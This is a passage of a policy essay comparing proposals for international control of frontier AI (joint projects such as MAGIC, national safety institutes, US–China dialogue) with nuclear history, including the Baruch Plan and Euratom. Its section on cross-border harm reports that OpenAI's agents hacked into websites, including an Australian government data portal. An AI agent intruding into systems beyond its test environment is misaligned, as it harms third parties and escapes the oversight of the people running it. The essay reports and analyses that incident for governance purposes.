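The conditional treaty is meant to make joining easier, since a state that signed would lose nothing until the auditors found an unacceptable risk. But a government that expected its own labs to reach that point first would know that it would probably have to stop first.

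### A single project for frontier AI

Under inspection, several labs still race each other while inspectors try to catch the dangerous ones. Some researchers would rather have governments build frontier AI together. The joint project's safety researchers would not have to ask a company for access to the model, because they would work where it was made.

The strictest version is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people. MAGIC would be the only organisation allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a ban on everyone else. It resembles the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international authority would have owned the most dangerous nuclear facilities.

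Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil would reserve for MAGIC the training of models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4, so the frontier labs would lose their main business. A similar plan by Tolga Bilge would reserve models above 10²³ FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, which would also do safety research. Bilge would also cap everyone, including the laboratory, at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

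MAGIC needs nearly every capable state to take part. If one refused and kept training its own models, the members would have to either force it to stop or fall behind it. The objection to the inspectorate therefore applies even more strongly to MAGIC, because joining would mean closing down a national industry instead of opening it to inspectors.

Belfield's allied partnership could start with far fewer members. The United States, its allies and private companies would run a pilot project, invest more if it went well, and gradually bring in the remaining frontier projects, leaving agreements with adversaries until last. Belfield expects that by 2030 a single training run could use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Very few organisations could compete at that scale anyway, and he argues that a joint project would be safer and more legitimate than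 one run by a technology giant or a single state.

The partnership is meant to end the race among Western companies, and it does not need China's consent. But it could worsen the race with China, which might respond by speeding up its own work.

### Intelsat and why the United States agreed to share

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has tried to design a joint project that the leading state might accept. Its "Intelsat for AGI", published in January 2026, is named after the organisation the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The paper proposes that countries build AGI together under American leadership, with partners holding shares and votes.

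Intelsat's members received ownership and votes in proportion to the money they put in. The American member was Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose. It began with about 61 per cent of the shares and also managed the system. Comsat could block any important decision, but to pass one it needed the support of other members with at least another 12.5 per cent.

At the time, the United States was far ahead of its allies in satellites and rockets, yet it had good reasons to share. An American satellite could carry a telephone call across the Atlantic only if a ground station in Europe could receive it, and state monopolies controlled the telephone networks in most of Europe. Partners also brought money and customers. A single Western system would be running before the Soviet Union could offer its own, and allies with a stake in it had less reason to build a competitor.

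The first arrangement was temporary, and the partners negotiated better terms in the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973. Under it, each member's share depended on how much it used the system, and no member could have more than 40 per cent of the votes. Comsat also had to hand over management to Intelsat's own staff. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival organisation, Intersputnik.

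The closest equivalent of the ground stations in AI is probably the supply of chips. American firms design the most advanced chips, but a Taiwanese company makes most of them with machines that only a Dutch company can build, so Taiwan and the Netherlands have something to bargain with. Still, the United States already gets the chips it needs by paying for them, and it has used diplomatic pressure to keep the Dutch machines out of China. It needed its partners' cooperation to have a global telephone system in 1964, but it can build frontier models without giving anyone a vote. The case for sharing now therefore rests more on cost, security and the wish to keep allies from starting their own projects.

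### The danger of a single project

Any successful joint project would put the most capable AI in one place. Whoever controlled it could gain a great military and economic advantage, and no rival lab of similar strength would exist to expose the project's mistakes or limit its power. If the project's managers adopted a bad safety method, every frontier model would have the same flaw.

Belfield replies that the industry is already concentrated. Regulators would need to watch only five to ten of the biggest companies in the world, and rising costs may reduce the number further. If a few organisations will control frontier AI anyway, he would prefer one that answers to several governments. He also thinks a joint project could guard its models better. When he wrote, no AI company had reached the third of five security levels that RAND, an American research institute, had set out, so none could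 be confident of stopping organised criminals or a thief on its own staff.

MAGIC relies on shared control, with member states supervising the project together and sharing its benefits. The protection this offers depends on the voting rules and on where the computers are. Under Intelsat's original rules, the other partners could not pass an important decision against American wishes. The same would be true of an AI project with those rules, and most of its data centres and staff would probably be in the United States. If a future US president decided to take the models for national use, the other members could vote against it but might not be able to stop it.

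The partners could ask for some of the data centres to be on their territory, or for a system of keys that no government could use alone. Both would make the project slower and more expensive, and the United States would have to agree to them while its companies are ahead.

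## The case for keeping safety research in national hands

A government that doesn't want a shared laboratory or foreign inspectors can test and study AI in its own institutes. It can still discuss the risks with other governments without sharing its models, data or staff. Governments do this more often than they publicly defend it, but there are serious arguments for it.

### Secrets, leaks and speed

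To judge whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know whether its answers are right. In the United States, most people with that knowledge work for the government or its weapons laboratories, and the law forbids them to share the details with anyone who lacks clearance. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, began checking Anthropic's models for this kind of knowledge. Tests of hacking ability raise a similar problem. An intelligence agency may know of unfixed flaws in common software and could check whether a model finds them, but it would not share the list with a dozen other governments.

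The secrecy argument applies to only part of safety research. Interpretability and most work on training don't require state secrets, so a shared agency could leave nuclear-related tests of AI models to national institutes and do the rest.

A broader worry is that pooled research could leak. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a uranium enrichment company jointly founded by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. He took Urenco's centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its bomb programme, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A shared AI agency would employ people from every member state and depend on each government to vet its own. But purely national vetting has also failed. Theodore Hall, an American working at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the first plutonium bomb.

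A national institute also works for a government that can act on what it finds. CAISI, the American testing office, belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs export controls. If its staff found a serious danger in an American model, they could take the evidence to colleagues with the power to restrict it. A shared agency would send the same evidence to all its members, most of whom could only complain to Washington. But a government that owns the institute can also suppress its warnings, especially if they would embarrass a national champion.

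International bodies are often slow, too. The Security Council took ten months to impose sanctions on Iran after the IAEA's board reported the country to it, while the US government took Fable 5 offline with a single order. The comparison is a little unfair to a research agency, because its scientists would not need member states to vote before each experiment. But governments would first have to agree on the agency's charter, budget and site, and national institutes are already testing models.

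### Several checks instead of one

A shared agency could make a mistake that every member then repeats. Suppose each test for a dangerous ability misses it in one out of five models that have it. If three institutes design their own tests, and the tests' errors are independent, all three will miss the ability in only one out of 125 such models (1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5). If they all rely on one common test, they will miss it in one out of five.

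Mistakes by separate teams are seldom independent. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. In a million test runs, different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would explain. AI institutes recruit from the same small profession and read the same papers, so their mistakes would probably overlap too. If each of three institutes missed one unsafe model in five, all three together would probably miss more than the one in 125 expected from independent errors, but fewer than one in five.

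A shared agency could also get the benefit of duplication by running two rival teams. CERN did this with its ATLAS and CMS detectors, whose teams worked separately and both found the Higgs boson in 2012. National institutes provide several checks on a model only if several of them can test it. Under strict national control, an American model might be tested only by an American institute. Duplication is therefore a reason to have many institutes, but only if host governments let foreign institutes test models developed in their countries.

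### What the US government wants

President Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). In the same speech, he called the technology "almost completely good" and said its bad elements needed careful management.

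At home, the Trump administration leaves much of that management to the companies. On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force, and no foreign government is a party to it.

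American officials also argue that staying ahead of China is itself a safety measure. In June Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In November he said American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a fuller version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wanted American labs to guard their research much better against Chinese spies, partly because a comfortable lead would give the United States time to deal with safety problems before anyone caught up.

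This reasoning allows for work with other countries. CAISI belongs to the international network of national testing institutes, which in February 2026 published practices its members agree on for automated tests, along with a list of open questions. CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). A shared agency could expect the United States to help on those terms, agreeing on how to measure models but keeping decisions about them in Washington.

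The US government is keener to work with allies on protecting technology than on research. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. On 20 November Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported. If he carries this out, it will be much harder for an international project to spread American-run computers among its members.

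### What the Chinese government wants

China's official position is based on sovereignty. In its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the government wrote that countries supplying AI abroad should respect other states' sovereignty and obey their laws, and that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI. It objected to exclusive groups that hold other countries back, but supported UN talks on an international institution to govern AI. It has since proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

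In these documents, Beijing is therefore defending its right to decide what it builds, but it does not argue that safety research should stay in national hands. The state newspaper Global Times reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that when Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen, he called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

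Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators broadly agree that further American chip controls will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. It also reported that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July. Three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again, this time to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in overseas data centres. A shared agency that let Chinese scientists use its American chips remotely would raise the same concern in Washington, even though the rule is not about safety research.

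### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Even so, Trump and Xi agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing in May that their officials would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). These are the first such talks under Trump, as Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Reuters, pointed out that each side's trade negotiators were mainly in charge. Those teams meet often, so the channel is fairly stable, but it also means that the same officials handle AI safety, tariffs and export controls.

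On 20 September, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to warn each other of AI incidents. The talks left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). By the end of that week's summit in Washington, both governments had announced that they would create the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which was to meet again by November.

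The White House published a fact sheet on the outcome, and the Chinese foreign ministry described it in similar terms. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, a break-in by an AI system or a market crash, and who would answer at each end.

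On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the next round to go further, with the US and China exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This would be a real step for the world's two leading AI powers, because each could learn from the other's methods without showing anyone its own models.

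After the Shenzhen talks, Bessent spoke mostly about military decisions, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in major ones. No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA. The two leaders were willing to put other matters in writing, and the same day they issued a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin on reducing nuclear risks, as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported. By late November, neither government had explained how the agreement on military decisions would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

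On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ reported that he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. A day earlier, he had rejected global regulation. The two statements are compatible if he mainly objects to rules made by many states, because he could refuse any guardrail in talks with Xi alone. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing quoted by Global Times, thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage.

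The G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December is the next chance to put an agreement in writing, and it suits a deal between two presidents better than the founding of a new agency. Trump and Xi are due to meet separately there, for the fourth time since May, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*. They still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce. The US government has been narrowing the G20's agenda and has not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank, according to myportal.gr's *ΗΠΑ*.

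Warnings and advice on testing count as coordination in Bucknall and colleagues' sense, since each country would keep working separately. Nothing the two governments have announced would give either access to the other's models or fund a joint experiment.

### Harm that crosses borders

The main objection to keeping safety research in national hands is that an accident at one country's lab can hurt people in another. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Australia could repair its portal but could not inspect OpenAI's test environment or order the company to stop the experiment. Only the US government, which Australian voters do not elect, had that power.

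A host government has some reason to prevent such accidents, because its own citizens may also suffer and other states may retaliate. But it will tend to give less weight to damage abroad. Suppose a precaution would cost American labs $50 million and prevent $20 million of damage in the United States and $100 million elsewhere. The world would gain $70 million, but a government that counted only its own country's costs and benefits would not require the precaution.

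Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same article, asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that an intrusion by stray AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A quick call over the channel between the two governments might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would not stop the intrusion, and the channel does not include Australia or any other third country.

The Australian case is a better argument for an international body with power over the labs than for pooling research alone. A shared research agency could have helped Australia learn how such agents behave and build better defences, but it could not have ordered OpenAI to contain them.

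### The questions in dispute

Supporters of national research, pooled research and international control agree on more than their slogans suggest. Most of them want models tested and governments warned of accidents. They disagree on a handful of questions that evidence can help to answer:

- Would states give up control of their labs? People who want inspectors or a joint project think a leading state might do so for the right price or after a bad enough scare. The other two groups doubt it.
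- Which research can states share? Pooling makes sense if useful safety methods can travel without carrying capabilities or secrets with them. If they can't, the case for national institutes is much stronger.
- Could a shared body see the models? Without access, its scientists would be studying older or weaker systems than the ones that worry people.
- Would members keep paying, and would labs use the results? An agency can survive for years on small contributions and publish good work that no company adopts.
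- Does better safety knowledge lower the risk when labs are racing? A lab that knows how to make each step safer may take bigger steps, and then some of the benefit disappears.

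## What decides whether states keep control of their own programmes

In June 1946 the United States offered to hand over its atomic industry, in stages, to an international authority, but the plan never started. In 1957 six European countries founded a community to develop nuclear power together. It still exists, but its members went on running the nuclear programmes they cared about most. Atomic energy, like frontier AI, was new, expensive and useful for weapons as well as industry, so these episodes are among the best evidence on whether states would give up control of their AI programmes.

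These governments were worried about what the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal call a sovereignty cost, the freedom of decision that a state loses under an international agreement. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), they argue that this loss is small when a state only promises to behave in a certain way. It is larger when an outside body can take decisions for the state, and largest when those decisions affect the state's own territory or its dealings with its citizens. Abbott and Snidal expect the loss to be large in military matters. States may still accept it if they gain enough, but they often limit it by making an agreement vague or non-binding, or by giving nobody the power to interpret it. The Paris declaration on AI of November 2026 did all three.

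### Why the planners of 1946 gave up on inspection

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, chaired the group, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. After seven weeks they proposed an Atomic Development Authority in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

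The consultants first tried to design a system in which states kept their atomic plants and foreign inspectors checked them, but they unanimously gave it up. Fuel for a power station and material for a bomb come from the same mines and pass through much the same plants, so an inspector would have to judge the owner's intentions. A single uranium separation plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants doubted that good scientists would take such dreary jobs, and they expected Americans to resent foreigners prying into their factories as much as anyone else would.

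Another objection, a technical one, was that inspectors could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of, and an operator who wanted to cheat would hide his discoveries. Barnard and colleagues concluded that the controlling body had to do its own research so that it knew at least as much as the people it controlled. But they thought national rivalry mattered more than any technical problem. As long as states ran the dangerous plants, each would suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to cheat too.

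The Authority would therefore have taken the dangerous activities away from states altogether. It would have owned or leased the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits, run the mines and refineries, owned the plants that separated uranium or made plutonium, and done research on atomic explosives. States, universities and companies could still have run small research reactors and made radioactive materials for medicine and industry. Later they could have run power stations on fuel leased from the Authority and treated to make it hard to use in a bomb.

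This would have made inspection much simpler. If the Authority alone could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would have been a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The scheme depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. The consultants admitted that if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron, control would be vastly more difficult.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report also proposed stages to limit what the United States would lose. The Authority would take over raw materials first, then industrial plants, and explosives last. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed for the first negotiations might save another country one year out of a five-year bomb programme. The plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the start. For the Soviet Union, this timetable meant letting foreign geologists survey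 its territory while the United States still had the world's only bombs.

### Baruch's penalties and the Soviet reply

Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's negotiator, presented *The Baruch Plan* (1946) to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. He kept the main idea of an authority in charge of the dangerous plants, and added that states would agree penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a licence. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender.

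A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant on its territory might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Baruch worried that this left too little time for a long debate in the Security Council. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the whole system of control was working.

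Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), which put disarmament first. States would promise not to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy all their stocks within three months, according to a cable from Australia's UN delegation (1946). Within six months they would pass laws with severe penalties for violations, according to Papers Past's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Each state would punish offenders on its own territory. Gromyko also proposed a committee to work on policing and sanctions, but Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control* reports that he called the importance of inspection greatly exaggerated.

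At the time only the United States had any stocks to destroy. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, answered that earlier bans had failed. He said that thirty countries had signed a protocol against gas and germ warfare in 1925, but the major states had still built up large stocks (Papers Past, *Soviet's Proposal*). Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, called the Soviet plan disingenuous in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* and accused the Soviets of obscuring the basic issue, inspection.

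The Soviet Union and the United States did move closer in late 1946. Soviet documents in Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientist in the Soviet delegation, warned in October that Moscow looked weak because it seemed to oppose any checking. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies linked to the Security Council. By December Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could take everyday decisions by majority vote. On 30 December the commission voted ten to none to adopt a report based on the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, described the veto over punishments as the only major disagreement left.

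That was probably too hopeful. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and the plan had failed by early 1947, according to OSTI's *International control*, an American government history. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up, and that Stalin did not expect Truman to give up American bombs either. This is one man's recollection, but it fits what both governments were doing. American leaders were bringing their soldiers home while a large Soviet army remained in Europe, and they did not want to lose the bomb as well. A compromise on the veto might have produced a treaty, but it would not have removed either side's reason for wanting the weapon.

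### The United States stops sharing with Britain

Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* in August, while the commission was still debating Baruch's proposals. The Act overrode a secret 1943 agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill to work together, even though British scientists had helped build the bomb at Los Alamos. Congress barred the sharing of industrial information until there were enforceable safeguards against military use, and it kept the wartime project's rigid secrecy, as FAS's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* explains.

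The first version of the bill provided for some exchange of scientific information with other countries. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, the final version made passing on "restricted data", civilian as well as military, punishable by death. Most members of Congress did not know about the agreement with Churchill, and the discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had alarmed them.

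Britain responded by building its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. Congress allowed a little more exchange with other countries in *Public Law 235* (1951). The US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs* records American officials arguing for more soon afterwards. They wanted allies to plan their defences better and to keep helping the United States obtain uranium ore. The United States had found it easy to cut off British scientists once it no longer needed them, but it still needed uranium from abroad.

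### What Euratom owned

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty founding the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, in Rome in March 1957. They were worried about imported energy, especially after the Suez crisis of 1956 interrupted their oil supplies, and they knew that nuclear research was very expensive. But Guzzetti (1995) points out in *A Brief History of European Union Research Policy* that governments saw nuclear research as a vital national interest, which made it a poor candidate for a body above the state.

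On paper, Euratom had extensive powers. It legally owned the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civil plants. Its Supply Agency had first claim on nuclear materials and the sole right to contract for them. Its inspectors could enter civil plants to check that operators were using the material as declared. A Joint Research Centre would develop reactors, under programmes of up to five years that every government had to approve. According to Laka, a Dutch nuclear documentation centre, the treaty's drafters also wanted the Commission, Euratom's executive body, to control patents and production licences for the centre's designs.

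Euratom held only the legal title to the nuclear material. Others ran the plants, and a company or state that had obtained the material lawfully could use it as it liked, as long as it accepted the safeguards. The Atomic Development Authority would have held the uranium and run the plants itself.

The treaty also left out defence, so Euratom's inspectors had no right to check material that a member had set aside for military purposes. This limited the loss of sovereignty enough for France to sign, but it left the most important part of the French programme outside the Community. France tested its first bomb in February 1960, and a law that December funded a nuclear strike force, according to CVCE's *Les causes de l'échec de l'Euratom*.

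### How the national programmes emptied the joint one

France had joined Euratom partly to monitor West Germany's nuclear industry and partly to get help with its own. It hoped its partners would help pay for a European plant to enrich uranium. They had no weapons programmes and could buy enriched uranium more easily from the United States, according to CVCE's *Why the EAEC failed*. France built its own plant at Pierrelatte instead.

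The members could not agree on a reactor either. French engineers favoured a type that ran on natural uranium, which France had, so it did not depend on American fuel. The other members preferred American reactors that used enriched uranium, and Euratom signed a cooperation agreement with the United States in November 1958. Meanwhile, the Joint Research Centre spent ten years on ORGEL, a third type cooled by an organic liquid. The Commission closed the project in June 1969. Leny and Orlowski's *The ORGEL Project* says this was just when it should have led to a large prototype. That year France also abandoned its own type as too expensive.

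Each Euratom member also wanted to get back roughly what it had paid in through contracts and jobs, a principle called "fair return". This is one reason the Joint Research Centre ended up with sites in four countries. West Germany refused to pay Euratom's prices for nuclear materials when the world market was cheaper. The Commission depended entirely on national contributions for its income, so it had little power to resist these pressures.

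Euratom's second five-year plan, which ended in 1967, came to 2,274 million francs (Gérard, *The European nuclear research crisis*, 1969), or about 455 million a year. In the late 1960s, the six member countries together spent about 4 billion francs of public money a year on civil nuclear research (Communauté européenne, *Resolving the Euratom crisis*, 1968). The joint programme was therefore only about a ninth of the total even before the crisis.

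When the plan ran out, ministers could not agree on another and passed a budget for a single year. In November 1968 the French research minister, Robert Galley, proposed a shorter list of joint projects that would need only 35 to 40 per cent of the research centres' staff. The ministers met again on 20 December and agreed during the night that in 1969 all six members would pay 120 million francs for a joint programme, and the five members other than France would pay another 120 million for projects of their own choosing. The two sums together came to about half the yearly average under the old plan.

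Gérard, who wrote for a federalist magazine, blamed governments that had kept their full sovereignty. He was especially angry that in November 1968 West Germany and the Netherlands had joined Britain, then outside the Community, to enrich uranium with centrifuges. That partnership became Urenco, which still operates. Its members were willing to pool sensitive nuclear work when they could choose their partners and sell the product, but they were less interested in a common programme that had to suit all six governments.

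Euratom had some successes. Its inspectors still check civil nuclear plants across the European Union, and in the 1970s it turned to fusion research, as *Rethinking Nuclear Integration* notes. Its members accepted inspection of their civil plants for decades while they were cutting back their joint research, which counts against the assumption that states will share research long before they accept inspection. France, however, had kept its weapons exempt from inspection.

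### Six possible explanations

The table compares the two cases with AI at the end of 2026 on six factors that might explain why states keep control.

| Factor | Atomic energy in 1946 | Euratom, 1957–1969 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Very high for both main powers | High for France, low for the other five | High, but hard to separate from commercial value |
| Whether one state can afford the work alone | The United States had already paid; the Soviet Union chose to | France could; the others could buy from the Americans | The United States and China can; most others cannot |
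| Size of the leader's lead | A monopoly that some insiders expected to be short | France led its partners but was behind the United States | Small, with American models slightly ahead of Chinese ones |
| Who owns the labs | Governments | A mixture of state agencies and private firms | Mostly private companies |
| Whether others can detect cheating | Only with great difficulty if states kept their plants | Yes, for declared civil material | Partly for data centres, hardly at all for copied models |
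| Outside threat or guarantor | Each power threatened the other, and nobody could protect both | The United States protected the members and sold them fuel | The two leaders fear each other; American allies depend on one of them |

Military value is the best-supported explanation. It explains why neither superpower gave way in 1946 and why France insisted on leaving defence out of Euratom. But the other five Euratom members had no bombs to protect and still did not build a strong joint programme. AI has the same overlap between civil and military uses that troubled the planners of 1946. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or an army exploit them, and export law has already given the US government a way to keep such models from foreigners.

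High costs do not reliably push states into pooling. The Soviet Union was poor and badly damaged by war in 1945, yet it paid for a bomb because its leaders thought they needed one. Euratom's smaller members could not afford a full nuclear programme, but they could buy American reactors. Belfield thinks that training the largest AI models of 2030 could take hundreds of billions of dollars. Most governments could never raise that much, but they may instead pay to use an American model or download a Chinese one, as Italy once bought American reactors.

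How long a state expects its lead to last can affect whether it seeks an agreement. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years, according to *The Manhattan Project*. They saw this as a reason to seek an international agreement. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, nearly five years later. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, had thought the Soviets might need as long as twenty years, and a government that believed him had much less reason to negotiate. The country behind also has a reason to resist an agreement, because it may freeze that country in second place. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accused Baruch of trying to do this to the Soviet Union.

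The two cases provide very little evidence about private ownership. Governments owned the American and Soviet atomic plants. In Western Europe, licence partners of General Electric and Westinghouse competed to sell American reactors, which made it harder to agree on a single European design. AI companies have more independence than either kind of firm had, and some signed the Paris declaration although the US government did not. But a government can still forbid what a company has promised, so an AI agreement may need the consent of both the company and the state.

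The planners of 1946 built their whole scheme around detection. Better inspection might have calmed American fears, but it would have done little to sway a Soviet government determined to have a bomb. Poor detection also does not explain Euratom's troubles, because its members quarrelled over money and reactors and hardly at all about cheating.

An outside protector can weaken the case for pooling by offering members something better. The United States supported Euratom politically, then sold its members the fuel and reactors they might have developed together. France did not trust the Americans to defend or supply it, but it responded with a national programme rather than a shared one. American allies who worry about losing access to American AI might do the same.

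### What the two cases cannot separate

Several of these factors changed together, so we cannot tell from two cases how much each mattered. In 1946 the Soviet Union valued the bomb, feared the United States, was behind and had the means to catch up. Any one of these might have been enough to make it refuse. France also had several reasons. It was the only Euratom member with a weapons programme, and it had the strongest nuclear industry and the least trust in American protection.

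Comparisons within the cases help a little. Congress cut Britain off from American secrets, although Britain was an ally that faced the same threat and had no plan to use them to attack anyone. So a leading state may refuse to share a military technology even with a close ally. Euratom's five non-nuclear members show that states with little military interest may also turn down a joint programme when they can buy what they need. CERN, which excludes military work and sells nothing, kept most of its members over the same years, although Yugoslavia and Spain left.

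The two cases suggest that states keep control when the technology matters for their security or their industry and they have a workable alternative to the common body. The alternative can be a national programme, a foreign supplier or a smaller group of partners. The pattern also fits Intelsat, where the United States needed foreign ground stations and had no other way to get them. But this explanation was made to fit cases whose outcomes are known, and it could easily be wrong about AI.

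### Whether nuclear history is a good guide to AI

Many researchers object to nuclear comparisons altogether. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the main criticisms. Nuclear weapons are one kind of military technology, while AI is used across the whole economy. Software is harder to find than a uranium plant. Private companies do most AI development, and progress is fast and unpredictable. Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas by 1946 the bombing of Hiroshima had shown how destructive nuclear weapons were.

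Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two technologies differ. It can supply concepts, help people avoid plans that have failed, and make bold proposals respectable by showing that serious people once considered something similar. Her example is Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude from the Baruch Plan's failure that rivals will reject a plan that locks in one country's advantage. This lesson is about bargaining and does not depend on the technology.

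Her reply is weaker as a defence of predictions. She included only works that used nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, so her sample leaves out many people who think drawing such lessons is pointless. She also notes that historians cannot test counterfactuals, such as whether a different veto clause would have changed the outcome in 1946. Nuclear history is good evidence that states may refuse control even when they understand the danger, but much poorer evidence of how likely the United States or China is to refuse today.

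The strongest objection to reviving the 1946 plan is that AI has many uses. The Atomic Development Authority could leave most research under national control because its planners could distinguish uranium mines and large plants fairly clearly from other activities. With AI, a single training run may produce a model that can work as both a customer-service assistant and a skilled hacker. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, and some of the researchers in Hatz's review think chip controls could make checking compliance manageable. Others point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation.

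### What would loosen national control

Military value would matter less if developers could separate dangerous abilities from the rest, for example by keeping knowledge of weapons out of general models. Governments could then guard the specialised systems and share more of the general ones. Military value would also matter less if generals came to see an unreliable AI system as more dangerous to its owner than to an enemy.

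States would give up control of their own programmes only if costs rose beyond what even the richest states and companies could pay, and nobody else was selling a good substitute. The second condition may not hold for smaller states. If the United States restricted foreign access to its best models for years and good Chinese models stopped being free to download, a joint programme would look much more attractive to Europe, Japan or Canada. Such a programme would not change who controls the American labs.

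A long period of near equality between the United States and China might help a deal more than a clear American victory. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other. The United States and China might reach a similar point if both decided that neither could get far enough ahead to be safe. A sudden breakthrough on either side would make a deal harder.

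Changes in ownership would loosen state control only if the labs were no longer within a single government's reach. Any one government would find it harder to command a company whose chips, staff and model weights were spread over several countries. American officials are now trying to keep data centres at home, which works against such a spread.

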